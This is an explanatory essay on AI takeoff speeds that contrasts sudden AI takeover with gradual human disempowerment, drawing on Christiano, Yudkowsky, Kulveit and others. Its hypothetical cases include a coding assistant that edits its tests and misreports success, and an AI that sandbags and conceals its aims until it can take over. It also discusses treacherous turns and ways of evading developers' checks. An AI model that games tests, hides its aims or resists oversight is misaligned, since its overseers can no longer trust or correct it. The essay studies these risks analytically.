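# Slow AI takeoff as protection against sudden takeover but not gradual disempowerment

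## Slow takeoff, sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

AI risk researchers call the period in which AI goes from a modest influence on the world to an overwhelming one "takeoff", and they have argued for years about how long it will last. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, debated the question on a blog. Hanson expected decades of piecemeal invention, much like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last between a few hours and a few years.

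Many people find a slow takeoff reassuring because gradual improvement in AI should give developers and governments time to notice and correct misalignment while the damage is still small. A misaligned AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Others reply that the extra time protects at most against an abrupt seizure of control by AI. They argue that people could still lose control gradually by handing decisions to AI systems because competitors are doing the same, and that a slow transition might even speed the loss.

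### Continuity, speed and polarity

"Slow" often refers to three properties of a takeoff at once: how closely it follows earlier trends, how much calendar time it takes, and how many developers or states are at the frontier.

Continuity has a fairly exact definition. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of technological history by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures it by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The technology has made a hundred years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts classed discontinuities of ten to a hundred years as moderate and anything above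 that as large. Nuclear weapons scored about 7,000 years on energy released per weight of explosive. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that many people remember as a breakthrough, scored less than ten years on its error rate.

Whether progress counts as continuous depends on the measure and on the curve used to extrapolate the earlier trend. Measured by cost-effectiveness, nuclear weapons were not clearly an improvement on earlier explosives. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 if the expected growth is linear or exponential, but none of more than ten years' progress if it is hyperbolic. Progress is continuous, then, if each new system is roughly what the earlier trend predicted on a stated measure.

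A slow takeoff can still be very fast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of the same debate, illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. When it climbs from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it climbs from 66 to 200 at the same growth rate, all of society changes within the year.

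The usual reference for takeoff speed in calendar time is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In a note for AI Impacts, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo summarises Bostrom's ranges as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Much of what people now call slow would be moderate on this scale. For the dispute over gradual loss of control, it is enough to call a takeoff slow if it lasts years or decades. Even that may not feel slow to people living through it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast episode about a proposal to slow AI development on purpose, describe a world in which economic growth would still roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

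Polarity refers to the number of leading actors. In a multipolar takeoff, several developers or states have comparable AI capability and none can dictate to the rest, whereas in a unipolar takeoff a single project is far ahead. Usage varies slightly here too. Kokotajlo elsewhere reserves "multipolar" for progress that many projects share, so he would presumably not apply it to a race between two or three.

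These definitions don't require the properties to occur together. One government laboratory could improve its systems steadily for fifteen years while nobody else came close, or a dozen companies could go through the whole takeoff neck and neck in eight months. Writers still group the properties together. The abstract of Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), for example, contrasts a breakthrough within a small group, labelled fast takeoff, with a continuous and more widely distributed acceleration. The properties may in fact be connected. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) lays out the case for the strategy in its title, but concedes that a slow, continuous takeoff probably involves more actors and a wider spread of powerful models than one laboratory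 jumping ahead. This is a prediction, and it could be wrong.

### Christiano's test, and the trouble with GDP

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on. Kokotajlo checked this general pattern against estimates of world output since prehistory and found two apparent exceptions, which suggests that a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be rare but not unprecedented. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming.

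A takeoff can pass this test and still be fast by ordinary standards. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The test sets no minimum gap between the two doublings, so a takeoff could go from ordinary growth to annual doubling in five or six years and still count as slow. Christiano's main point was that slightly worse systems would arrive before the most powerful ones and transform the world themselves, so he expected the large effects of AI to start earlier than they would in a fast takeoff.

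There is also a way for gradual technical progress to fail the test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts tiny and grows quickly, it hardly shows in the total until just before it dominates. Christiano answered with some arithmetic, on the assumption that AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is simply human output plus AI output. Call human output 1 and let AI output, *a*, multiply by *g* each year. Total output first doubles within a year when

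(1 + *ga*) / (1 + *a*) = 2, that is, when *a* = 1 / (*g* − 2).

The boundary between slow and fast takeoff lies near AI output tripling every year. At that rate, the one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output equals human output. Four years earlier, AI output was about 1/81 of human output, so AI growth alone has raised the total from 1.01 to 2 times human output. Ordinary growth in human output carries the total past a full doubling, so the takeoff just qualifies as slow. If AI output quadruples every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only half of human output. The economy is then 1.5 times its pre-AI size, and ordinary growth is too small to complete a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast.

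Christiano wrote that takeoff could be slower than in the model because people and AI systems may produce more together than separately, or faster because AI labour may go disproportionately into AI research. He had given fast takeoff a 30% chance when he proposed the test and now gave it 40–50%, nearly all of it in scenarios close to the boundary. So by this measure, much of the disagreement between "slow" and "fast" is about which side of the boundary very similar histories fall on.

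A more basic objection is that economic output may be the wrong thing to watch. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Growth is a good proxy only if the AI capabilities that speed it up are closely related to those that bring about the point of no return, and the delays before each effect are similar. Kokotajlo thought this unlikely. Automating much of the world's work requires AI that is cheaper than people, along with new factories and products, whereas a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to become the power behind a political faction. He also drew an analogy to European colonialism, though he warned against leaning on it heavily. European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by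 1700, but world growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

Yudkowsky also expects growth figures to lag because regulators may keep useful systems off the market for years and a deceptive system might hide how capable it is. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because AI products should have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies and so could spread before much better versions replaced them.

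Kokotajlo proposed calling a takeoff slower the more it meets five conditions in the period before the point of no return: smaller failures come first and people can learn from them, the AI systems in use differ from one another, concern about the risk is widespread, many projects share in the progress, and the world is already changing in strange and rapid ways. He admitted that this is hard to measure. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* uses a narrower measure, the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could automate all of them. This measure covers what AI can do, not how quickly businesses adopt it.

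### Two ways of losing control

A sudden takeover is a rapid, decisive seizure of control by misaligned AI that people cannot reverse. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* gives a short example. An AI system has a goal that is incompatible with human survival. Its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it estimates that it would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that people could not survive. Its developers would switch it off if they knew this, so it behaves well and performs below its ability for a year, and then it acts. Until then, the developers see no sign of trouble that they can recognize. The system's capabilities grow along a smooth curve the whole time, so continuity alone does not rule out a sudden takeover.

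Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, and it needs no coordinated seizure of power. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025). Under the pressures the paper describes, an insurer might let an AI system price its policies, then manage its investments, then choose whom to hire. Rivals whose managers still check each decision are slower and lose business, so they stop checking. The same happens in other industries. Over twenty years, wages shrink as a share of income, and the government comes to depend on taxes from AI companies, which gives ministers less reason to care what voters think. National income rises every year, and no AI system ever disobeys an instruction. When a majority finally wants to change course, strikes don't work because the economy no longer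 depends on human labour, and elections have little influence left.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or even grow richer while making a shrinking share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. GDP is a poor guide to either because it could look excellent throughout, which is a different objection from Kokotajlo's.

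### The claims in dispute

In epistemology, a defeater is a consideration that removes the support for a belief. Here, a partial defeater is a fact that would block some routes to catastrophe but leave others open. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment a 10% chance each and treats them as exclusive, for a total of 20%. She then learns that takeoff will be slow and cuts the chance of sudden takeover to 2%. If nothing else changes, her total falls to 12%. If she also concludes that a slow takeoff raises the chance of gradual disempowerment to 15%, her total is 17% and most of the reduction is lost, while raising that chance to 18% would cancel the reduction entirely.

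The time-to-fix claim is that gradual progress gives people time to notice misalignment and correct it before it becomes catastrophic. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this claim in a passage quoted in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff*, arguing that if takeoff is slower, developers can work out by experiment how to make AI safe, and society has longer to adapt. For the claim to be true, misalignment has to appear in systems too weak to do irreversible harm, and in a form that people recognise. The failures of weaker systems have to resemble those of stronger ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over, so continuity matters as well as calendar time. Developers have to find a remedy before the next dangerous step. In a multipolar world, every developer whose systems could do catastrophic damage also has to apply it, including those that would lose a lot by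 delaying.

The weak form of the erosion claim is that people could still lose control gradually even if AI progress is slow and multipolar. For this to be true, there only has to be one way that people could lose control without a sudden seizure of power and that they would not use the extra time to prevent. This is compatible with the claim that slow takeoff gives people time to fix problems. If both claims are true, slow takeoff is only a partial answer to the risk of losing control. Someone who thinks it is a complete answer must also believe that people would use the extra years to notice and reverse the gradual loss of control, even when every AI system involved is doing what its owner asked.

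The strong form of the claim is that slow, multipolar progress makes gradual loss of control more likely than a faster or more concentrated takeoff would. For that to be true, additional years and competitors would have to increase the pressure to delegate, or the opportunities for misuse, more than they increase people's capacity to correct course. Because the claim concerns slowness and multipolarity together, evidence that competition erodes control supports only part of it. A slow takeoff under one dominant developer might go differently.

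The strong form of the claim could be true for a trivial reason. A sudden takeover leaves no time for gradual disempowerment, so preventing sudden takeovers makes gradual disempowerment more likely, just as people who survive heart disease are more likely to die of cancer. The strong claim is interesting only if it means that, among worlds with no sudden takeover, people in the slow, multipolar ones are still more likely to lose control.

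## The argument that gradual progress gives time to fix misalignment

The time-to-fix claim is easier to test one premise at a time. Take an imaginary coding assistant that learns to pass its tests by editing them and then reports that its code works. If its developers notice, find out why it happened, change the training and carry the change over to the next model, an early failure in a weak system has made a stronger one safer. In full, the argument has six premises:

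1. Weaker systems show the failures that stronger ones will have.
2. People can see those failures.
3. Researchers can find the causes.
4. The fixes still work on the next, more capable system.
5. Developers apply the fixes before the next dangerous step.
6. People do not pass a point of no return before then.

All six conditions have to hold for each dangerous kind of failure, so a company could fix many kinds of misbehaviour this way and still miss a dangerous one.

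### Who makes the argument

The best-known version is Sam Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in 2023. Altman wanted developers to release less powerful systems first and learn from them, to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations. A gradual transition would let people see what was happening, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were still fairly low. But he thought that once AI could speed up its own development, the last stages would probably go quickly even after a slow start, and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

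Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* based the argument on continuity. The company wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress were discontinuous, developers could only practise for that moment, by treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. If progress is continuous, they make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing models becomes part of the safety work. The company cautioned that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

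People who favour short timelines and a slow takeoff add that developers can use each generation of AI to help align the next, such as using GPT-5 to help align GPT-6. They argue that checking alignment research is much easier than doing it, and that the work needs only narrow abilities. If today's models are harmless, they should be able to help build a slightly better assistant that is also harmless, and so on. The argument depends on each step being small, so continuous progress would be valuable even in a fairly fast takeoff.

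The same people think a year during takeoff is more useful than a year before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems and governments can see what they are regulating. They also worry that if developers wait while chips become more plentiful, somebody will later train a far larger model all at once, causing a jump in progress. One weakness in this reasoning is that a company can speed up its own research much more easily than it can slow a takeoff, since the pace of takeoff depends mostly on the technology.

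### Failures that appear early and in plain view

Researchers can only experiment on AI that cannot kill everyone, and they then have to apply what they learn to AI that can, so the two situations always differ in at least that respect. This is Yudkowsky's central argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He compares it to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by watching what they do with ten dollars, when even a person who hasn't changed can work out which sum is worth stealing.

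Others expect the warning signs to come sooner. In a comment that a reader quoted under *Irretrievability*, the researcher Sam Marks suggested that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to iterate. Christiano, also quoted there, thinks researchers can learn a lot about alignment from ordinary trial and error.

*More Was Possible* (2025), Collier's critical review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example in which gradual progress did leave time to fix misalignment. "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, responded with jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. By the time of the review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and such open hostility was extremely rare. However, Collier agrees that techniques that worked on a model from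 2023 may not work on more capable and autonomous systems. Sydney's behaviour was also an unusually visible failure.

Yudkowsky does not deny that people learn from weaker systems. As several readers of his essay pointed out, the dispute is over whether they learn enough, which depends on how much of what is true of weak systems is also true of strong ones. Neither the billion dollars nor Sydney shows how much that is.

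A system might also hide its aims, like the AI in the previous section that behaves well until it can win. Bostrom calls the switch from good behaviour to openly pursuing those aims a treacherous turn. Gradual progress should in principle produce systems that deceive badly before it produces ones that deceive well, but Yudkowsky has argued that the earlier systems may reveal little. A system that could conceal only 95% of what it was doing would expect developers to catch it and so would not start, while one that could conceal everything would go ahead. Its behaviour would change suddenly even though its skill at concealment had grown smoothly. Until then, developers might see a model that had learned to avoid whatever they punished, and conclude that the training was going well.

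This assumes that the weaker system judges its own abilities accurately. One that overrated itself would try something and fail, and its developers could learn from the attempt. Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), which gives catching AIs in an attempted takeover as an example of learning from non-existential failures. Yudkowsky thinks the stage of imperfect concealment might last only a couple of hours. In a slow takeoff it could last for months or years, which would give developers more time to catch such attempts if they are looking for them.

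### Symptoms, causes and fixes that carry over

If the developers of the coding assistant catch it cheating, they might penalise every edit to a test file until the rate of such edits falls almost to zero. The assistant may have learned to write honest code, or it may have learned to cheat where nobody checks, perhaps by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The rate would fall in both cases, so the developers can't use it to tell whether they have removed the cause or only the symptom. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has said that if alignment only required training away easily detectable bad behaviour, he would not expect developers to fail. The harder cases are those where good behaviour could come from more than one underlying aim.

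Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a strategy that would work with less understanding. Developers would prioritize safeguards that let them catch and correct a misaligned model even if nobody had solved alignment in general, much as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter.

How much protection this gives depends on how often training goes wrong in the first place. Say the checks catch 90% of misaligned models and never reject a good one, and a company keeps training new models until one passes, with each attempt independent of the last. If 20% of attempts produce a misaligned model, the chance that the model that passes is misaligned is

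(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2%.

If 80% of attempts produce a misaligned model, the same checks leave a chance of

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 29%.

The second company would have a clue that something was wrong, because it would reject 72% of its models, compared with 18% at the first. But extra time to train and test more models would not lower the 29%. The company would need better checks or a training method that went wrong less often, and both probably require somebody to understand the cause.

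Even a genuine fix may stop working as models improve. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because they relied on human supervision and people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The plan to use AI for alignment research is meant to get around this. As evidence that AI can help, OpenAI's 2025 post cites work in which AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws, and work that used its o1 model's reasoning to improve the model's alignment. The company added that nobody had yet proved that greater intelligence could align superintelligence.

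*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* appears in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series whose authors speak only for themselves. It points out that the research on critiques dates from June 2022, a year before OpenAI announced that its techniques would not scale. The more serious objection is that nobody knows how to build a system that will reliably try to solve alignment. A system clever enough to succeed might also be clever enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart those two levels of ability are.

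A slow takeoff gives people longer to use AI for alignment research while it is still safe, provided that AI can do good alignment research well before it becomes dangerous. If the two abilities arrive together, a slow takeoff delays both but doesn't create a safe period for using AI in this way.

Progress can also look smooth on a graph while the engineering changes abruptly. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, a co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when companies release models very often with minor changes each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would always be that similar to earlier ones. OpenAI's own post gives some reason for this doubt. It describes models that reason step by step before they answer as a "new paradigm", and the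 company's caveat about lessons from other training methods applies most strongly to such a change.

### Applying the fixes in time

A change can be predictable and still too fast to manage. MIRI's response argues that OpenAI blurs this distinction when it treats a continuous world as a safer one. OpenAI predicts that the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s, and that the transformation will begin within a few years. MIRI's response reads this as centuries of change compressed into a few years, which it finds hard to reconcile with a gradual and manageable transition. The general point is right, though this reading goes a little further than OpenAI did, since the company predicted when the transformation would begin but not when it would end.

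The time gained from gradual progress depends on how long a fix takes compared with how quickly AI improves. If capability on some measure doubles every *d* months and a fix takes *r* months, the newest systems will be 2^(*r*/*d*) times as capable as the one that failed when the fix is ready. With an 18-month fix and a doubling time of six months, they will be eight times as capable. With a doubling time of a year, they will be only 2.8 times as capable, so halving the pace cuts the ratio by almost two thirds. The formula assumes that developers keep releasing new systems while they work on the fix, and a developer that stopped until the fix was ready would have no capability gap.

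Yudkowsky's account of the fall of France in 1940 fits this pattern. France began building the Maginot Line, its border fortifications, in 1929. Its commanders expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days and probably a week, which would give them time to move troops into position, but the Germans got through fast enough to win. Yudkowsky points out that the invasion was continuous, with one battalion crossing the border after another, but France could hardly redesign and rebuild its defences between battalions. One reader replied that gradualness failed in this case because building fortifications takes so much longer than advancing an army. The analogy therefore applies to AI only if fixing a model also takes much longer than improving one.

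The time it takes to fix a problem includes the months a company spends deciding whether it has one. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the 2025 post set a bad precedent on this point. In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version because of concerns about misuse. It released a partial version later and the full model months after that. The 2025 post presents this as outsized caution that would make sense if AGI arrived suddenly. Nolan reported that Brundage, who took part in the discussions, replied that nobody's reasons had depended on a sudden arrival. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which he considered an early case of iterative deployment.

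In Brundage's account, learning from deployment includes holding a model back while its developer finds out what it does. He feared that the post shifted the burden of proof, so that a company would keep shipping unless it had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". That would defeat the purpose of gradual progress, which is supposed to let people act on early and ambiguous signs. OpenAI had written in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of risks and benefits shifted, but it didn't name a threshold.

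People don't always apply a fix they already have. According to one commenter on *Irretrievability*, at least two people had worked out before 1986 how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode in the circumstances in which one later did. They described it in classified reports, but the authorities thought the technical fix too expensive for such a risk and relied on a rule in the operating manual. The control room did not display the value operators needed to follow that rule. This is a single reader's account, but it shows how every earlier premise of the argument can hold and the fix can still come too late. Another commenter, writing under *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, thought that optimists often ask whether people could solve alignment, while pessimists ask whether they will.

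### The first critical try

All of this learning has to happen before AI systems can take over. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith ties the "first critical try" to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. If they are misaligned at that point, people may not get to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky used the phrase in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he did not claim that any of the difficulties would be impossible to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He and Soares write in their book that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test."

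Collier objects that this depends on a fast takeoff, which the book barely mentions and never defends. She argues that if AI progress is continuous, people will have more than one attempt, even if progress is relatively fast. In response to an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky denied that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff, and he wrote his 2026 essay partly to show why. Its main claim is that a project can allow only one attempt even if most of its steps allow several. For example, a shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but its founders may get only one chance to make the company succeed.

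Two of his examples come from space flight. NASA lost contact with *Mars Observer* in 1993, after an eleven-month flight and three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had slowly leaked past a valve and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes and knew the relevant physics, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months in zero gravity. The *Viking 1* lander, by contrast, could accept new software by radio, which gave engineers a way to correct mistakes. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna at the orbiter, so the lander could not receive another. For AI, the equivalent would be a failure that damaged people's ability to inspect, retrain or switch off the system, leaving them unable to fix even problems that were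 repairable in principle.

Carlsmith offers the moon landing as a counterexample. People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, usually by practicing in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one. He acknowledges that the worry about AI is that nobody can do this with it. Some of Yudkowsky's readers noticed that his military example can support either side, since Germany also had only one try at invading France in 1940 and succeeded. Having only one attempt makes failure more serious, but the chance of failure depends on how hard the task is and how good the practice has been.

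Part of the disagreement is about which AI systems to count. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, points out that the "It" in the title refers to a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Almost by definition, nobody gets a second attempt at that. Collier also counts the weaker systems that come first, which give people many attempts at something similar. In a reply quoted there, she wrote that gradual progress is a strong reason to think people might be fine, and that she never meant they definitely would be. In an exchange under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill, another critic of the book, likewise denied thinking that all would be well as long as the trend lines held.

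A slow takeoff would also give developers more time to replace today's AI techniques before the critical try. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a more sympathetic review, distinguishes the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence from the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it with techniques like today's. The reviewer finds something like the second claim plausible but doubts the arguments from it to the first. Carlsmith would also like people to avoid some critical tries altogether by making sure no single AI system is ever in a position to take over, though he thinks other kinds are harder to avoid once superhuman AI agents work throughout the economy.

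### Would accidents make people stop?

If fixes come too slowly, people could still stop building more powerful systems until the fixes catch up. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) treats this as one of four main ways humanity could survive AI, any one of which would be enough. It calls this one a cultural plateau, in which people ban the research. In a technical plateau, AI never becomes extremely powerful because the science is too hard. In the other two, either powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people can reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do.

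A ban would need almost the whole world to agree, even though every company and state would gain from continuing. The three philosophers think accidents could change this, and that people who want a ban should be ready to use them. They also think safety work that prevents small accidents may reduce the chance of a ban, because people who never see AI do harm have little reason to stop it. The argument for gradual progress has the same problem, because the better developers are at fixing early failures, the less alarming the record looks and the harder it becomes to persuade anyone to halt when developers meet a failure they can't fix.

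Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that accidents would lead to a ban on the technology. If an AI system malfunctioned and killed a few people, the companies that profit from it could call it a technical glitch and promise a patch. A disaster too big to explain away might come too late to stop the technology. Deceptive systems might cause no serious accidents until they were powerful enough to take over. Sterri and Skjelbred also question whether it could be right to let people be seriously harmed for the sake of a ban that might never happen or might be unnecessary.

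Some advocates of a ban would rather build support for it on anger about lost jobs, which companies can't easily pass off as a glitch. But this requires automation to arrive as a sudden shock. If workers lose their jobs gradually, some find work in new industries, others may blame themselves for failing to retrain, and governments can ease discontent with small concessions. A slow transition would therefore give people more time to negotiate a ban but less reason to demand one, though this is an argument about political psychology and not a finding.

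Cappelen and colleagues also define survival in a way that leaves out much of what worries people about gradual disempowerment. They count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive, but not a world in which AI systems hold political control and leave people much freedom in their private lives. A strategy could therefore succeed by their definition and still leave people without control of the state.

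### What slowness supplies

Continuous progress makes it more likely that weak systems will fail in the same ways as strong ones, and that a fix for one system will work on the next. This is not guaranteed, because a new training method can change how systems fail even while their capabilities stay on trend. Slower progress gives researchers more time to find the causes of failures and developers more time to apply fixes. It also lengthens any period in which systems try to deceive people but are still bad at it.

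Neither property reveals a well-hidden aim or shows whether a fix has removed the cause of a problem or only a symptom. A slow takeoff also does not remove the point of no return. It gives people more practice before they reach it, but the value of that practice depends on how closely it resembles the situation they will face. Competing developers may also still be unwilling to hold back a profitable model while they investigate, since a slow takeoff does not change that.

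## The argument that slow, competitive change removes human control

People might lose control even if developers fixed every misaligned AI system they built. Kulveit and colleagues make the most detailed case for this. They observe that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work, cooperation and attention. As AI takes over more of what people contribute, institutions need them less. People can still vote and choose what to buy, but they have less to withhold if institutions don't respond to those choices.

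### Why institutions need people

A government needs people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist who argued that this reliance pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. A state has a reason to build schools if it needs skilled workers, and to extend political rights if it needs willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers to obey orders, and they sometimes refuse. If a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies and use AI systems to police and to interpret the law, it could manage without most of this cooperation.

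Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Their governments need little tax from citizens, which tends to reduce political engagement, and they can use oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, though, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state needs almost nothing from its people.

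Culture also depends on people, because ideas have always needed human minds to carry them. A movement that ruined its followers therefore usually died out with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit on harmful ideas will weaken once AI systems write, recommend and respond to much of what circulates. They give the example of Sydney, the hostile Bing persona, whose outbursts users posted online and journalists wrote about. The text ended up in the training data of later models, and another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B, would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The pattern thus persisted after the fix that Collier describes, though it has done little harm.

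People have influence in the economy because companies need workers and workers spend their wages on things they want. Losing this influence could look encouraging at first. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Workers who judged automation by their pay would approve of it until quite late.

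### One company's path

An imaginary family-owned company with 300 employees makes concrete panels for buildings. Its history could follow the "Production Web", a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

The company buys an assistant that reads its accounts, schedules and messages and recommends which orders to take and what to charge. Managers check every recommendation and change a few. After a year or two, they find that their changes lose money more often than they make it. A competitor has let similar software send out quotes by itself, so it gives builders a price in three minutes, while the company takes two days. The managers stop checking small orders, and later large ones.

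By then the builder, the cement supplier and the haulage firm have also automated their purchasing. Their systems can complete a contract in seconds, so a company that requires a person's signature delays the others. The panel company replaces its managers and then its factory workers, all with generous retirement packages. Its directors still meet every quarter and see record profits, but they can't tell from the reports why the company buys and sells what it does. If they brought back human approval, they would lose most of their customers.

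The market could move the same way even if nobody at the company changed their mind. Suppose two companies start with equal sales, and the one that keeps human approval grows by 2% a year while the other grows by 10%. After twenty years, the cautious company has 18% of their combined sales, and after forty years it has less than 5%. Kulveit and colleagues quote a remark by MacInnes and co-authors about competition between states that also applies to companies: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." If unchecked software made enough expensive mistakes, though, the cautious company would grow faster and gain share instead.

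The company's choices also affect the town. The council has lost the income tax of 300 workers but collects more from the company. A former employee who wants the council to limit automation can still vote, but he can no longer strike, and the company's taxes help pay his benefits. When the council proposes a limit, the company's software drafts an objection and the council's software summarises it for the councillors. Residents ask their own AI assistants what to think of the dispute. Nobody has broken a law, and every system has done what its owner wanted.

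Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state may not rein in the economy, nor voters the state, because influence between institutions can run in either direction. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to sway both legislation and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If automation destroys wages and the government replaces them with payments, people can eat, but they lose economic leverage over the state and become dependent on it. If the government regulates culture to protect people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over how they see the government.

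Countries face the panel company's dilemma too. A country that keeps people in charge of its army and economy may fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies could be those whose populations have the least influence. They therefore expect rules that limit AI's role to be mostly stopgaps. Companies will also try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them.

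### No jump and no scheming

The company never needs a sudden advance in AI. Each new version of the assistant could be exactly as good as the trend predicted, because the company hands over the next job once the assistant becomes cheaper or faster than the person doing it. Progress could even stop for a few years while companies went on handing over tasks that existing software did well.

Gradual loss of control also doesn't require hidden aims. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single culprit or defining event. Much of the work of managing the risk would therefore come after developers release AI, in how society adopts it and whether society meets people's basic needs.

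This makes it a poor fit for the time-to-fix argument. Developers checking for early failures look for a model that cheats, lies or disobeys. At the panel company they would find a model that gives accurate quotes for concrete. The failure, if it is one, would show up in different measurements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

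### Different routes to the same loss

Other writers reach similar conclusions from different starting points, but they disagree about whether the AI has to be misaligned and what the outcome would be.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasts decisive risks with accumulative ones. On the decisive view, which Toby Ord has defended, an existential catastrophe is a single event that settles humanity's future. Kasirzadeh thinks this view overlooks a second path, in which smaller harms, usually treated as matters of ethics or social policy, accumulate until they cross a threshold. In her scenario, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations together make a society less resilient, until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived. The catastrophe that Kulveit and colleagues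 describe could instead leave society rich and orderly but no longer under human control.

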